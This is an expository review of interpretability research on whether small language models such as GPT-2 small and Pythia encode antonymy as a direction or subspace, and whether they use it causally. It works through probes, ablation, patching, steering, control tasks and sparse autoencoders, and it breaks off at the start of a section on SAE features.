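# Antonym and opposite-meaning subspaces in small transformer language models, and whether the models use them

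## Opposite words, GPT-2's internals and what counts as causal use

Antonyms are words with opposite meanings, such as *hot* and *cold*, *dead* and *alive*, or *buy* and *sell*. A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. While computing a prediction, it represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Researchers have found directions in the space of these vectors that seem to encode opposition, such as where a word lies between *good* and *bad*, or whether two words in the prompt are opposites. Most of this work concerns GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a few models of similar size. Showing that the model uses such a direction to predict the next word is harder than finding the direction, which may only correlate with antonymy.

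### Kinds of opposites

Gradable opposites, such as *hot* and *cold*, lie on a continuous scale, with *lukewarm* between them and *boiling* beyond *hot*. Complementary opposites, such as *odd* and *even* for whole numbers, divide a domain in two with nothing left over. Converse opposites, such as *teacher* and *pupil*, describe one relation from its two sides. If Ann is Ben's teacher, Ben is Ann's pupil. Some linguists, following Alan Cruse, use "antonym" only for gradable adjectives. Here it covers all opposites, as it does in WordNet, the lexical database from which many researchers take their test pairs.

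Cruse also observed that opposites share most of their properties and differ saliently along one dimension. Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013), in *Computing Lexical Contrast*, call this the dimension of opposition. A giant and a dwarf both eat, walk and think, but they differ in height. For some pairs, such as *city* and *farm*, the dimension is hard to name. Cruse's observation explains why people looked for directions in models. If a model represents meanings in a space, one dimension of meaning might be one direction in that space.

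The categories overlap, and people don't always agree on how to apply them. Mohammad and colleagues asked crowd workers about 1,556 pairs from WordNet, with about eight people per pair. On average, 92 percent of annotators agreed with the majority on whether a pair had any contrast in meaning, but only 78 percent did on whether the two words were opposites. Many pairs fitted more than one category. Most textbooks would class *hot* and *cold* as gradable, but Mohammad and colleagues list them as "disjoint", because something at room temperature is neither. So a list of "antonyms" usually mixes relations with different logic. A direction along which words line up suits a scale with a middle, but it is much less clear what would lie halfway between *buy* and *sell*.

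### Why opposites look alike to a model that learns from text

Methods that derive a word's vector from the words around it give *hot* and *cold* similar vectors because the two words appear in the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates this long-standing problem with the sentences "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". In GloVe, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector, the nearest neighbours of *small* include *large* and *big* as well as *tiny* and *little*, according to *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019). *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers, the type of network to which GPT-2 belongs, also have this problem.

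Mohammad and colleagues took 1,358 strongly contrasting pairs and built, for each, a synonym pair and a random pair that shared one of its words. They scored how similar the contexts of the two words were in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English text. Contrasting pairs averaged 0.064, synonyms 0.056 and random pairs 0.036, so opposites occur, on average, in slightly more similar contexts than synonyms do. The spread within each group was as large as the average, so the score cannot reliably classify individual pairs. Opposites also appear near each other more often than synonyms do. On a measure that is zero when two words appear within five words of each other no more often than chance, contrasting pairs averaged 1.47, synonyms 0.41 and random pairs 0.03.

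Text does contain some evidence of the difference between a word and its opposite. Mohammad and colleagues recall a 1989 experiment in which people saw sentences with an adjective removed, and most of them did not mistake the missing word for its opposite. Phrases such as "from X to Y" and "either X or Y" also tend to pair opposites. A model that treated *hot* and *cold* as interchangeable would do badly on a sentence about ice. The vectors for the two words should therefore be alike in most respects, with a small difference that a search for an "antonym subspace" tries to isolate.

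### GPT-2 small and the Pythia models

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads. OpenAI first reported 117 million parameters by mistake, and some papers still give that figure, including *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025).

The model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector for the token's position. Each layer then computes something from the running vector, called the residual stream, and adds the result back in. Later layers can receive information about *hot* only through the residual stream at some position.

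Attention heads move information between positions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes each head by two matrices. The QK matrix determines how strongly the head attends from one token to another, and the OV matrix determines what it writes into the residual stream. Because each head works internally with 64 numbers, its OV matrix can write in at most 64 independent directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream. Each layer also contains a small feed-forward network, the MLP, that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities.

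In the prompt "The opposite of hot is", the model predicts the next word from the vector at *is*, but the word whose opposite it needs, *hot*, is one position earlier. For the model to answer *cold*, some attention head has to carry information from *hot* to *is*, and some component has to change that information from representing *hot* to representing *cold*.

GPT-2 small is far behind current models, but researchers still choose it because it is easy to run and they can build on earlier work. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares it to the white mouse of the biology laboratory. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) used it because its weights are open and it runs on consumer hardware, which mattered for a study with more than 24,000 experiments. Researchers can also compare new results with circuits already found in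 the model. Wang and colleagues traced how 26 attention heads let it complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*, and *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) lists a second known circuit, for comparing years. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of separate features, also already exist for GPT-2 small. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses two of them as baselines, with 24,576 and 32,768 features.

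EleutherAI built the Pythia models to support this kind of research. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and 48 heads, and Pythia-160M has 12 layers and 144 heads, the same as GPT-2 small. Results from models this small may not carry over to larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt studied two kinds of attention head that help a model learn a task from examples in the prompt. The two kinds mattered about equally in their 70-million-parameter model, but one mattered much more in larger models.

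### Three things an "antonym subspace" can be

Suppose someone reports an antonym subspace in GPT-2 small. The claim could mean three quite different things.

An antonym subspace could mean an **axis of opposition**, a direction with the two words of a pair at opposite ends. If *h* is a word's vector and *u* is a direction of length 1, the product u·h gives the word's position along *u*. On a temperature axis, *hot* scores high, *cold* scores low and *lukewarm* falls between. Such an axis always exists for a single pair, because any two distinct vectors lie at opposite ends of the line that joins them. It is only interesting if it also puts *boiling* and *chilly* in the right places, or works in sentences that weren't used to find it. Even then, it is an axis of temperature, so it may not separate *big* from *small*, and it doesn't identify *cold* rather than *freezing* as the opposite of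 *hot*.

Or it could mean an **antonymy signal**, meaning information that two given words are opposites, whatever they are about. *Hot* and *cold* should trigger it, and so should *big* and *small*, but *hot* and *warm* should not. The signal depends on both words, and it should be the same in either order because antonymy is symmetric.

That symmetry rules out the simplest proposal, a single "oppositeness" direction in the difference between two word vectors. A linear classifier with weights *w* and offset *b* gives the pair these scores in its two orders:

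w·(h_hot − h_cold) + b  and  w·(h_cold − h_hot) + b

The scores for the two orders add up to 2*b*, as they do for every other pair of words. If the classifier scores one antonym pair above zero in both orders, *b* is positive, and no pair can score below zero in both. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, starts from the linguist Lynne Murphy's definition, on which antonyms share all their contextually relevant properties but one. He asks whether that property corresponds to one direction in embedding space, and reports that the answer from earlier work is a thorough "no". One hypothesis in that work is that the salient dimensions vary between antonym pairs.

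A signal can still exist in a more complex form. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tests for one with a probe that scores words *w* and *v* as e_wᵀWe_v, where e_w and e_v are the words' vectors and *W* is a learned matrix. For a fixed first word *w*, the probe scores e_v along a single direction, Wᵀe_w, but this direction is different for each first word.

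An axis can contribute to such a score. If positions on the temperature axis are measured from its midpoint, the product of the positions of *hot* and *cold* is negative because the words lie on opposite sides. But the product is also negative for *tropical* and *freezing*, which Mohammad and colleagues count as contrasting words rather than opposites. The signal could also exist without any axis, because *hot* and *cold* occur together so often that a model might encode them as a familiar pair.

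The remaining possibility is a **word-to-opposite map**, a computation that turns *hot* into *cold* and *big* into *small*. If *hot* and *cold* differed only along the temperature axis, the model could turn one into the other by flipping its position on that axis. But the same flip would not change *big*. A general antonym map must therefore either select the right axis for each word or use something like a stored list of pairs, which would not require an axis.

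Evidence for one of the three therefore does little to support the others. An attention head whose OV matrix maps *hot* to *cold* could produce an opposite, but the model might still have no scale with *lukewarm* in the middle, and might be unable to detect that *hot* and *cold* are opposites when both are in the prompt. Similarly, a clean temperature axis would be expected in a model that can distinguish hot soup from cold soup, even if it has never linked the two words as a pair.

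### Subspaces and three ways to intervene on them

A subspace generalises a single direction to a handful of them. Choose *k* vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, an orthonormal basis, and make them the columns of a matrix *U* with 768 rows. The matrix

P = UUᵀ

is the projector onto the subspace: *Ph* is the part of *h* that lies inside it, and *h − Ph* is everything else. With a single direction *u*, *Ph* is just (u·h)u.

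To learn what the subspace does, researchers stop the model at some layer and position, replace *h* with an altered vector *h′*, and let the remaining layers run as usual. There are three standard alterations:

- Ablation: h′ = h − Ph
- Patching: h′ = h + P(h_source − h), where h_source comes from another prompt
- Steering: h′ = h + av, where *v* is a chosen vector and the number *a* sets the strength

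A toy example with three numbers in place of 768 shows the difference. Suppose the first number carries temperature, so that *hot* is (2, 5, 1), *warm* is (1, 5, 1) and *cold* is (−2, 5, 1), and *P* keeps the first number and sets the others to zero. Ablation turns both *hot* and *cold* into (0, 5, 1), so nothing at that position distinguishes them any longer. Patching *hot* with *cold* as the source gives (−2, 5, 1), which is *cold*. Steering *hot* with v = (1, 0, 0) and a = −4 gives the same result, but the same steering turns *warm* into (−3, 5, 1), which is colder than *cold*. This happens because steering adds a fixed amount to the existing value, whereas patching sets the content of the subspace to a value that the model produced on some prompt.

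Zero ablation assumes that zero means "no information", but Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may depend on the average activation. They found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which in the notation above is h′ = h − Ph + Pm, where *m* is the average over a set of reference prompts. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across those prompts, so its effect depends on which prompts are chosen. If *m* is an average over temperature words, ablation removes the information about which temperature a word denotes but keeps the information that it denotes a temperature. Averaging over all adjectives would remove both.

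Patching avoids arbitrary values, but it can give false positives when the subspace is small. In steering, a large enough *a* moves *h* far from its usual values, and the output may then change for almost any *v*.

For these reasons a result means little without a matched control, the same intervention with a random direction. Matching size alone is not enough, because a random direction in 768 dimensions captures on average only 1/768 of a vector's squared length, while a selected direction may capture far more. Removing the selected direction could then do more damage simply because it removes more of the vector, so the control must also match the amount removed.

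### Necessity, sufficiency and the probe's output

Ablation tests whether a subspace is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Patching and steering test whether the subspace is sufficient, meaning that inserting its content produces the behaviour where it was absent. The usual measure is the logit difference, which for "The opposite of hot is" would be the logit of *cold* minus the logit of *hot*. This measure suits opposites well because both words fit most of the same contexts, so an intervention that only made the model more likely to mention temperature could raise both logits without changing the difference.

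Both tests can mislead. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads that had not been copying it took over. An ablation without effect may therefore mean either that the model did not use the subspace or that other components compensated for its loss. Damage from an ablation, in turn, does not necessarily mean that the ablated part has a specific role. In the same study, the model still performed well when any single MLP was knocked out, except the one in the first layer. That MLP need not specialise in identifying who received the drink, because later computation may depend on it for many other purposes.

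Misleading evidence of sufficiency is even easier to produce. Adding the unembedding vector of *cold* minus that of *hot* near the end of the network will raise the logit difference between the two words for reasons unrelated to antonymy. A vector that makes the model answer *cold* after *hot*, *small* after *big* and *early* after *late* would be much better evidence, because no single word's logit could explain all three answers.

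Evidence of causal use also depends on whether one measures the probe's output or the model's. A linear probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains on a finished model's activations. Its score is w·h + b, so adding *aw* to the activation raises the score by *a* times the squared length of *w*, whether or not the model uses that direction. The same change can affect the next token only through the remaining layers. If the third number in the toy vectors correlated with antonymy but no later layer responded to it, a probe on that number would be accurate. Ablating the number would ruin the probe, and patching it would reverse the probe's answer, but neither would change the model's predictions.

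In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and a larger model to tell antonyms from synonyms and other related pairs. They define necessity and sufficiency by the probe's margin, which is its logit for the right relation minus its logit for the strongest rival relation. Necessity is how far this margin falls when they set the most relevant sparse-autoencoder features to zero, and sufficiency is how far it rises when they inject those features into unrelated word pairs. They state that they do not claim a causal effect on token prediction. Since they select the features by the size of the probe's coefficients, some effect on the probe is to be expected.

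Better probes give stronger evidence that information is present, but they don't show that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues train a second probe on random vectors and subtract its performance, to correct for what a probe can learn just from how common each label is. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of such information, and add that researchers still need to consider carefully what its presence allows them to conclude.

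To show that a model uses an antonym subspace, an experiment must change the subspace and find that the model's own choice between *cold* and other answers changes more than under a matched control. The model must also give the opposite before the intervention. If GPT-2 small does not answer *cold*, an ablation has no behaviour to remove, so a null result is not evidence about whether the model uses the subspace.

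## Evidence from distances and probes

The simplest way to look for a direction of opposition is to subtract one word's vector from the other's. This works if someone decides in advance which word goes on which side of the subtraction. *Semantic projection* (2018) built a size axis from three words for large things (*large*, *big* and *huge*) and three for small things (*small*, *little* and *tiny*) by averaging the nine possible differences between the two groups. Averaging helps because single differences are noisy. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the properties in that study, a single difference had an average cosine similarity of only 0.533 with the mean of the other eight.

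### Why the order of a pair matters

Antonymy is symmetric, so if the order of words within each pair is random, each difference a − b has a random sign. The average over many pairs then tends to zero, even if every pair differs along the same direction. So a near-zero average is not evidence against a shared direction.

A non-zero average is hard to interpret too, because real lists may not order the words in each pair randomly. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) found that antonym pairs occur in text in a preferred order. If a list follows that preference, the average difference may only separate the kind of word people mention first from the kind they mention second.

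The remedy is a quantity in which the sign cancels. Multiply each difference by its own transpose, and add up the resulting matrices:

C = Σ (a − b)(a − b)ᵀ

Swapping *a* and *b* changes the sign of both factors, so *C* stays the same. For any direction *u* of length 1,

uᵀCu = Σ (u·(a − b))²

which is the squared distance between the two words along *u*, summed over all pairs. The top eigenvector of *C* is the direction that makes this sum as large as possible, and its eigenvalue is the sum itself. The first *k* eigenvectors span the *k*-dimensional subspace that captures the most squared length. This is principal component analysis (PCA) without its usual first step of subtracting the mean. The mean depends on the order of the pairs, so subtracting it would bring the old problem back, unless the researcher enters every pair in both orders.

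Suppose *hot* and *cold* differ only along a temperature axis, *tall* and *short* only along a height axis, and *rich* and *poor* only along a wealth axis, with the three axes at right angles:

- hot − cold = (2, 0, 0)
- tall − short = (0, 2, 0)
- rich − poor = (0, 0, 2)

The average difference is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which looks like a shared direction. Each first word scores about 1.15 higher than its opposite along it. Listing *short* before *tall* changes the average to (2/3, −2/3, 2/3), a different direction, although the words are the same. The mean of these averages over all eight ways of ordering the words within the three pairs is zero.

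The matrix *C* correctly shows that no direction is better than any other here. It has 4 in each diagonal position and 0 elsewhere, so uᵀCu is 4 for every direction *u*, a third of the total of 12. Software that computes the top eigenvector will still return one, but the choice is arbitrary, which is apparent only from the equal eigenvalues. If *hot* and *cold* were 3 apart instead of 2, the eigenvalues would be 9, 4 and 4. The top eigenvector would then be the temperature axis, with 53 percent of the total, but it still would not separate *tall* from *short* at all. Scaling every difference to length 1 beforehand prevents one long difference from dominating.

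Any three differences fit into three dimensions, so the three eigenvectors together capture all three pairs regardless of which words are used. A more informative test is to measure how much the subspace captures of a pair that wasn't used to find it, such as *fast* and *slow*, and compare that with a synonym pair and a random pair. The comparison is needed because word vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so differences between any words would produce some large eigenvalues.

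Real word vectors look fairly similar to the toy example. In *Semantic projection*, a difference for one property had an average cosine similarity of 0.095 with the axis of another property, an angle of 84.5 degrees. *SemAxis* (2018) also found low cosine similarities between its 732 axes, each defined by one antonym pair. However, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) placed words on 28 antonym axes in the embeddings of Google's newer Gemma models, and found that the scores reduce to a few dimensions. These closely resemble evaluation (good or bad), potency and activity, the dimensions psychologists find in people's ratings of words.

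Both findings can hold, because words' scores on two axes can correlate even when the axes are at right angles. For example, if most words for dangerous things are also words for fast things, danger and speed scores will correlate whatever the angle between the axes. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore applies PCA separately to the scores of 360 words on 32 axes and to the 32 axis vectors themselves. Even if many antonym pairs share a good–bad component, that component is an axis of opposition rather than an antonymy signal.

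*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) applies PCA to the differences between antonyms' token embeddings in GPT-2 small, the vectors that enter the first layer. It sorts 30,932 whole-word tokens into 40 clusters and analyzes the five that contain at least two of its 231 antonym pairs. In these five, the spread of words along the main antonym direction averaged 0.91 times the cluster's radius, and Korun takes values near 1 as a sign that this direction is a dominant feature of the cluster. But if a cluster spreads about evenly in all directions, two random members are about 1.4 radii apart, so an axis through any two words would pass the same test. Without a comparison with random pairs from the same clusters, the figure is weak evidence about opposition.

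### A swirl in two dimensions

Luisto also began with difference vectors, and looked for patterns in them with UMAP, a method that plots high-dimensional data on a plane and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. His data were antonym and synonym pairs of adjectives, nouns and verbs from the Stuttgart dataset. He took the word vectors from GloVe, the similar method word2vec, the input embeddings of Google's BERT, and two commercial embedding models from OpenAI, but not from GPT-2.

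Luisto also made two control sets by randomly re-pairing the words in the antonym pairs and, separately, those in the synonym pairs. The UMAP plots showed a loop, which he calls a swirl. Real antonym pairs were mostly separate from re-paired antonyms, and real synonym pairs from re-paired synonyms. The swirl appeared with several UMAP settings and in several embedding models, but disappeared when he measured distance by cosine similarity or concatenated the two word vectors instead of subtracting them. PCA and t-SNE produced no swirl either, though one of the OpenAI models gave other non-trivial shapes. Without the re-paired sets, most plots became much noisier.

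Luisto does not explain the shape. The length of the differences may contribute, since ordinary distance, unlike cosine similarity, depends on length. If re-paired words are further apart than real pairs, length alone would help to separate them from real pairs. It would not separate antonyms from synonyms, because both have much the same range of similarities in his data.

His classification results are more useful for the question of a shared direction. Without UMAP, logistic regression, a linear classifier, distinguished antonyms from synonyms with an accuracy between 0.47 and 0.52 when no word appeared in both the training and test sets. A linear classifier trained on differences would be expected to score this way if the order of the words in each pair is arbitrary. A small neural network, which can learn non-linear patterns, scored between 0.64 and 0.85 on the same split. For BERT,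 it scored 0.70 on that split and 0.84 on the dataset's standard split, where words can recur in different pairs. This suggests that some of its success on the standard split came from memorizing individual words.

After the UMAP step, the network's accuracy on BERT rose from 0.70 to 0.93. Luisto points out that this isn't comparable with ordinary classification, because UMAP arranges the test pairs together with the training pairs before anyone assigns labels. A UMAP plot can show that antonym differences lie near other antonym differences, but it doesn't give an antonym direction that one could ablate or patch. UMAP bends and stretches the space, so a straight line on the plot doesn't correspond to any single direction in the original space.

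### Equal distances, but a successful probe

Diera and Scherp tested language models, including the two small ones most relevant to this report. They drew 5,000 word pairs from WordNet, with 1,000 each of antonyms, synonyms, hypernyms (*dog*, *animal*), hyponyms (*dog*, *beagle*) and random pairs with no relation. They used 80 percent of the pairs for training and 20 percent for testing. The split was lemma-disjoint, meaning that no word occurs in both sets, even in another inflected form. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", which gave 15,000 examples.

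They ran every sentence through the model and averaged the activations over the sentence's tokens at each layer. They then rescaled each coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The table gives the probe's highest test accuracy at any layer.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
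|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Hypernym | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponym | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Random pair | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Antonyms were the easiest class in all three models. Choosing the best layer on the test set slightly inflates the probe's score, but the average score over all layers of GPT-2 was still 0.68. Wide confidence intervals made the best layer hard to identify, so the result doesn't show which layer to intervene on.

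Cosine similarity gave very different results. Diera and Scherp compared average similarities within and between groups of synonyms, antonyms and random words at the embedding layer, a middle layer and the final layer. In Pythia-70M, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly at the embedding layer but not at the later two. In GPT-2, the groups were almost indistinguishable.

The two results are compatible because cosine similarity adds up all coordinates, and the largest ones dominate the sum. Suppose *hot* is (100, 1), *warm* is (100, 0.8) and *cold* is (100, −1). The cosine similarity of *hot* and *cold* is 0.9998, and that of *hot* and *warm* is 1.0000 to four decimals. This difference would be lost in an average over many words, but the sign of the second coordinate still separates *hot* and *warm* from *cold*. A probe can put all its weight on that coordinate, and rescaling makes this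 easier by putting the coordinates on a similar scale. Diera and Scherp similarly conclude that overall similarity is a poor guide to what activations contain.

The inputs also differed. Diera and Scherp measured cosine similarity without the sentences, whereas the probe used sentences that contained both words. When GPT-2 processes *cold* in "The word hot relates to cold", its attention heads can add information about *hot*, so the activation at *cold* may reflect both words.

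If the model processed each word separately, a linear probe on the average of the two vectors would add up a score for each word. The scores for *hot*–*cold* and *big*–*small* would then have the same total as those for *hot*–*small* and *big*–*cold*, so the probe could not rank both real pairs above both false ones. Information about the relation therefore has to come from layers in which the model combines the two words. But the probe can also do well by adding up properties of single words, if words in antonym pairs tend to differ from words in other pairs.

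### Other ways to get the answer right

Such differences are likely in WordNet data, which has hypernyms and hyponyms for nouns and verbs but not for adjectives. A probe that recognises an adjective can therefore rule out two of the five classes. Diera and Scherp kept WordNet's proportions of 66 percent nouns, 23 percent verbs and 11 percent adjectives. If those proportions hold across the whole dataset but not within each relation, the few hundred adjective pairs are spread over only three classes, and part of speech is a useful clue to the relation.

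Prefixes are a more serious worry. Many antonyms in WordNet pair a word with its negated form, such as *happy*–*unhappy* or *able*–*unable*. Diera and Scherp dropped words with hyphens, underscores or capitals and words of one or two letters, but none of these rules removes *unhappy*. A lemma-disjoint split doesn't help either. If *happy*–*unhappy* is in the training set and *able*–*unable* is in the test set, the sets share no words, but they share a prefix that is almost enough to identify the pairs as antonyms. Averaging over all tokens would preserve this clue, because the prefix may have its own vector when GPT-2 splits a rare word into pieces. If the released data contain many such pairs, some of the 0.73 comes from spelling. It would be easy to count these pairs and to retest the probe only on pairs like *hot*–*cold*. A harder test would include pairs that have a prefixed word but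 are not antonyms, such as *unhappy*–*sad*.

The probe's peak accuracy on random pairs is 0.68 in GPT-2. Diera and Scherp call these pairs controls and write that they stay below most of the real relations, but in their table only antonyms score higher than random pairs in GPT-2 and Llama. Random pairs have no shared relation for a model to encode, so the probe must recognise them by something else, perhaps that the words have unrelated topics or are rarer. This doesn't make the antonym result an artefact, but it does make high accuracy on one class weak evidence that the model represents the relation behind that class. If the accuracy for a class is the share of its pairs that the probe labels correctly, the antonym score also doesn't count pairs from other classes that the probe wrongly labels as antonyms.

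The difference between 0.73 and 0.68 is less certain than the reported intervals suggest. Diera and Scherp give a 95 percent interval of ±0.03 for each figure, which is no wider than the interval for 600 independent examples would be. But the test set has only about 200 pairs per class, each in three very similar sentences. If a pair's three sentences usually give the same result, the interval should be closer to ±0.06.

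Familiarity is another possible explanation, because opposites often appear together in text. One of the sentences in the study, "A and B are connected", produces the common phrase "hot and cold". A model trained to predict the next word will give *cold* a high probability there, and a probe might use that probability. Reversing the pairs would help test this, because "cold and hot" is a less common phrase but the words are still antonyms. Diera and Scherp reversed hypernym, hyponym and random pairs, but not antonyms.

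Cao and colleagues designed a test without several of these clues. They used only nouns, shared no lemmas between the training and test sets, and took the two words' vectors from different sentences. They scored the probe by its F1, which counts both missed antonyms and false alarms, minus the F1 of the same probe on random vectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which Diera and Scherp's probe reached 0.98, the probe scored 0.15 for antonyms and 0.46 for unrelated pairs. On FastText, an older method of the same kind as GloVe, it scored 0.16 for antonyms. When they required the probe to give the right answer for a pair in both orders, the antonym score on Llama was 0.05.

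The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause. Cao and colleagues used final-layer vectors and a different kind of probe, and they had only 137 antonym pairs, as WordNet senses, against 500,000 unrelated examples, which makes false positives common. Still, a large part of the high accuracy may depend on having both words in one sentence. The model may compute the relation once both words are present, or it may respond to a pair that often appeared together in its training data. Testing the probe on re-paired antonyms like Luisto's would help show whether it responds to pairs at all. If it labels *hot*–*small* as antonyms as readily as *hot*–*cold*, it has only learned what kind of word tends to have an antonym.

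### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a general method for checking whether a probe's success reflects the model or the probe. Hewitt and Liang assign each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

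Their main example was recognising parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates GPT-2. A linear probe was right 97.2 percent of the time on the real task and 71.2 percent on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. This more flexible probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, and it could have learned almost any labels. The result supports Diera and Scherp's choice of a linear probe, though even the linear probe memorised many of the random labels.

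Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That inference fails for an antonym probe with a lemma-disjoint split. As Hewitt and Liang note, a probe can beat chance on the control task only for words it saw in training. If the test set has no such words, control accuracy is at chance by design, and any probe that does well on the antonym task will have high selectivity, even if it only detects the prefix *un-*.

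*Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a different criticism of control tasks. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the most selective probe. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain random labels. Activations identify the word, and each random label depends only on the word, so a probe's ability to memorise words is not necessarily a flaw.

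A control for antonyms should therefore target a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this in a different setting. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe might learn only the position. One control probe is therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which keeps the relationship between position and label but breaks any other relationship between activation and label. The real probes did better than this control in all 50 cases. On AUROC, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the average margin for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.284.

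The same idea would work for Diera and Scherp's data. One could shuffle the relation labels among pairs with the same parts of speech and the same use of prefixes, train a second probe on the shuffled labels, and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. Prefixes and parts of speech could not explain the remaining accuracy. Ruling out frequency and familiarity would require shuffling within groups matched on those as well.

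### What a probe's weights identify

Even if the antonym probe passed all these tests, its weight vector would be a questionable candidate for the direction that the model uses. The probe has one weight vector for each of its five classes and picks the class with the highest score. Adding the same vector to all five leaves every decision unchanged, so only the differences between them, such as antonym minus synonym, have a definite meaning. The antonym vector alone depends on which of these equivalent solutions the training procedure selects. The weights also apply to rescaled activations. Expressing them as a direction in GPT-2's residual stream requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate, which increases the relative weight of coordinates that vary little.

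A more basic problem is that the best direction for reading a property is generally different from the direction along which the property changes the activation. Imagine activations with two coordinates (s + n, n), where *s* is 1 for antonyms and −1 for other pairs, and *n* is unrelated noise. Antonyms and other pairs differ on average only in the first coordinate. But the best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise and leaves exactly *s*. Steering along (1, −1) would change the second coordinate as well, which carries no information about antonymy and which the model may use for something else. For two classes that have normally distributed activations with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are

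w ∝ Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the class averages. The two directions agree only in special cases, such as when the noise is equal in all directions.

The probe's weights are also rarely the only ones that work. Many coordinates of GPT-2's activations are correlated, and removing one probe direction often leaves enough information to train another. The probe reads an average over the sentence, while the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token. Because the probe is linear, its score on the average is the average of its scores on the tokens. Scoring each token separately would be a simple way to check whether the antonymy signal is at the second word, at a prefix, or at the end of the sentence.

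*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared how well probes recover sentence structure from several models, including GPT-2, with how well those models do on targeted grammar tests. It found no broad, systematic relation between the two, and found that deliberately irrelevant probes could correlate with a single test by chance. A similar comparison for antonyms would set the probe's score for *hot*–*cold* against how strongly GPT-2 predicts *cold* after "The opposite of hot is".

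## Evidence from sparse autoencoder features and groups of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions, called features, from a model's activations alone, whereas a probe's direction also depends on the labelled pairs used to train it. If an SAE feature responds to opposites, that response therefore doesn't come from a list of antonyms. However, such a feature is hard to recognise among tens of thousands of others.

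### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a long list of numbers with one entry per feature, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each *d* is a direction of length 1 in the residual stream, and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of *h*. For GPT-2 small, the number of features *m* is often 24,576, which is 32 times the number of coordinates. The standard training objective, which Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, take as their starting point, is to minimise

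½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total activation, so most features stay at zero on any given token. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

Each feature has two directions, which can differ. Its row of W_enc determines when the feature is active, and its *d* determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

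Because ReLU prevents negative activations, one feature can't be +2 for *hot* and −2 for *cold*. An SAE could use two features that point in opposite directions along the temperature axis, but if it has room for one feature per word, the penalty may favour that instead. In the earlier toy example, *hot* is (2, 5, 1) and *cold* is (−2, 5, 1). If one feature represents what the words share, (0, 5, 1), and another represents the hot end of the axis, reconstructing *hot* takes activations of about 5.1 and 2, for a total of 7.1. A single feature that points straight at *hot* needs an activation of only 5.5, which reduces the penalty. With one such feature for each word, the features for *hot* and *cold* point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 22/30, or 0.73, even though the words are opposites.

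### Features for the word "opposite"

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up the features of published SAEs. For each feature, it shows how often the feature is active in a sample of web text and which tokens its decoder direction raises or lowers most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. It also shows a short label that a language model wrote, in these cases GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. The label is a hypothesis about what activates the feature, and it is sometimes inconsistent with the other data on the page.

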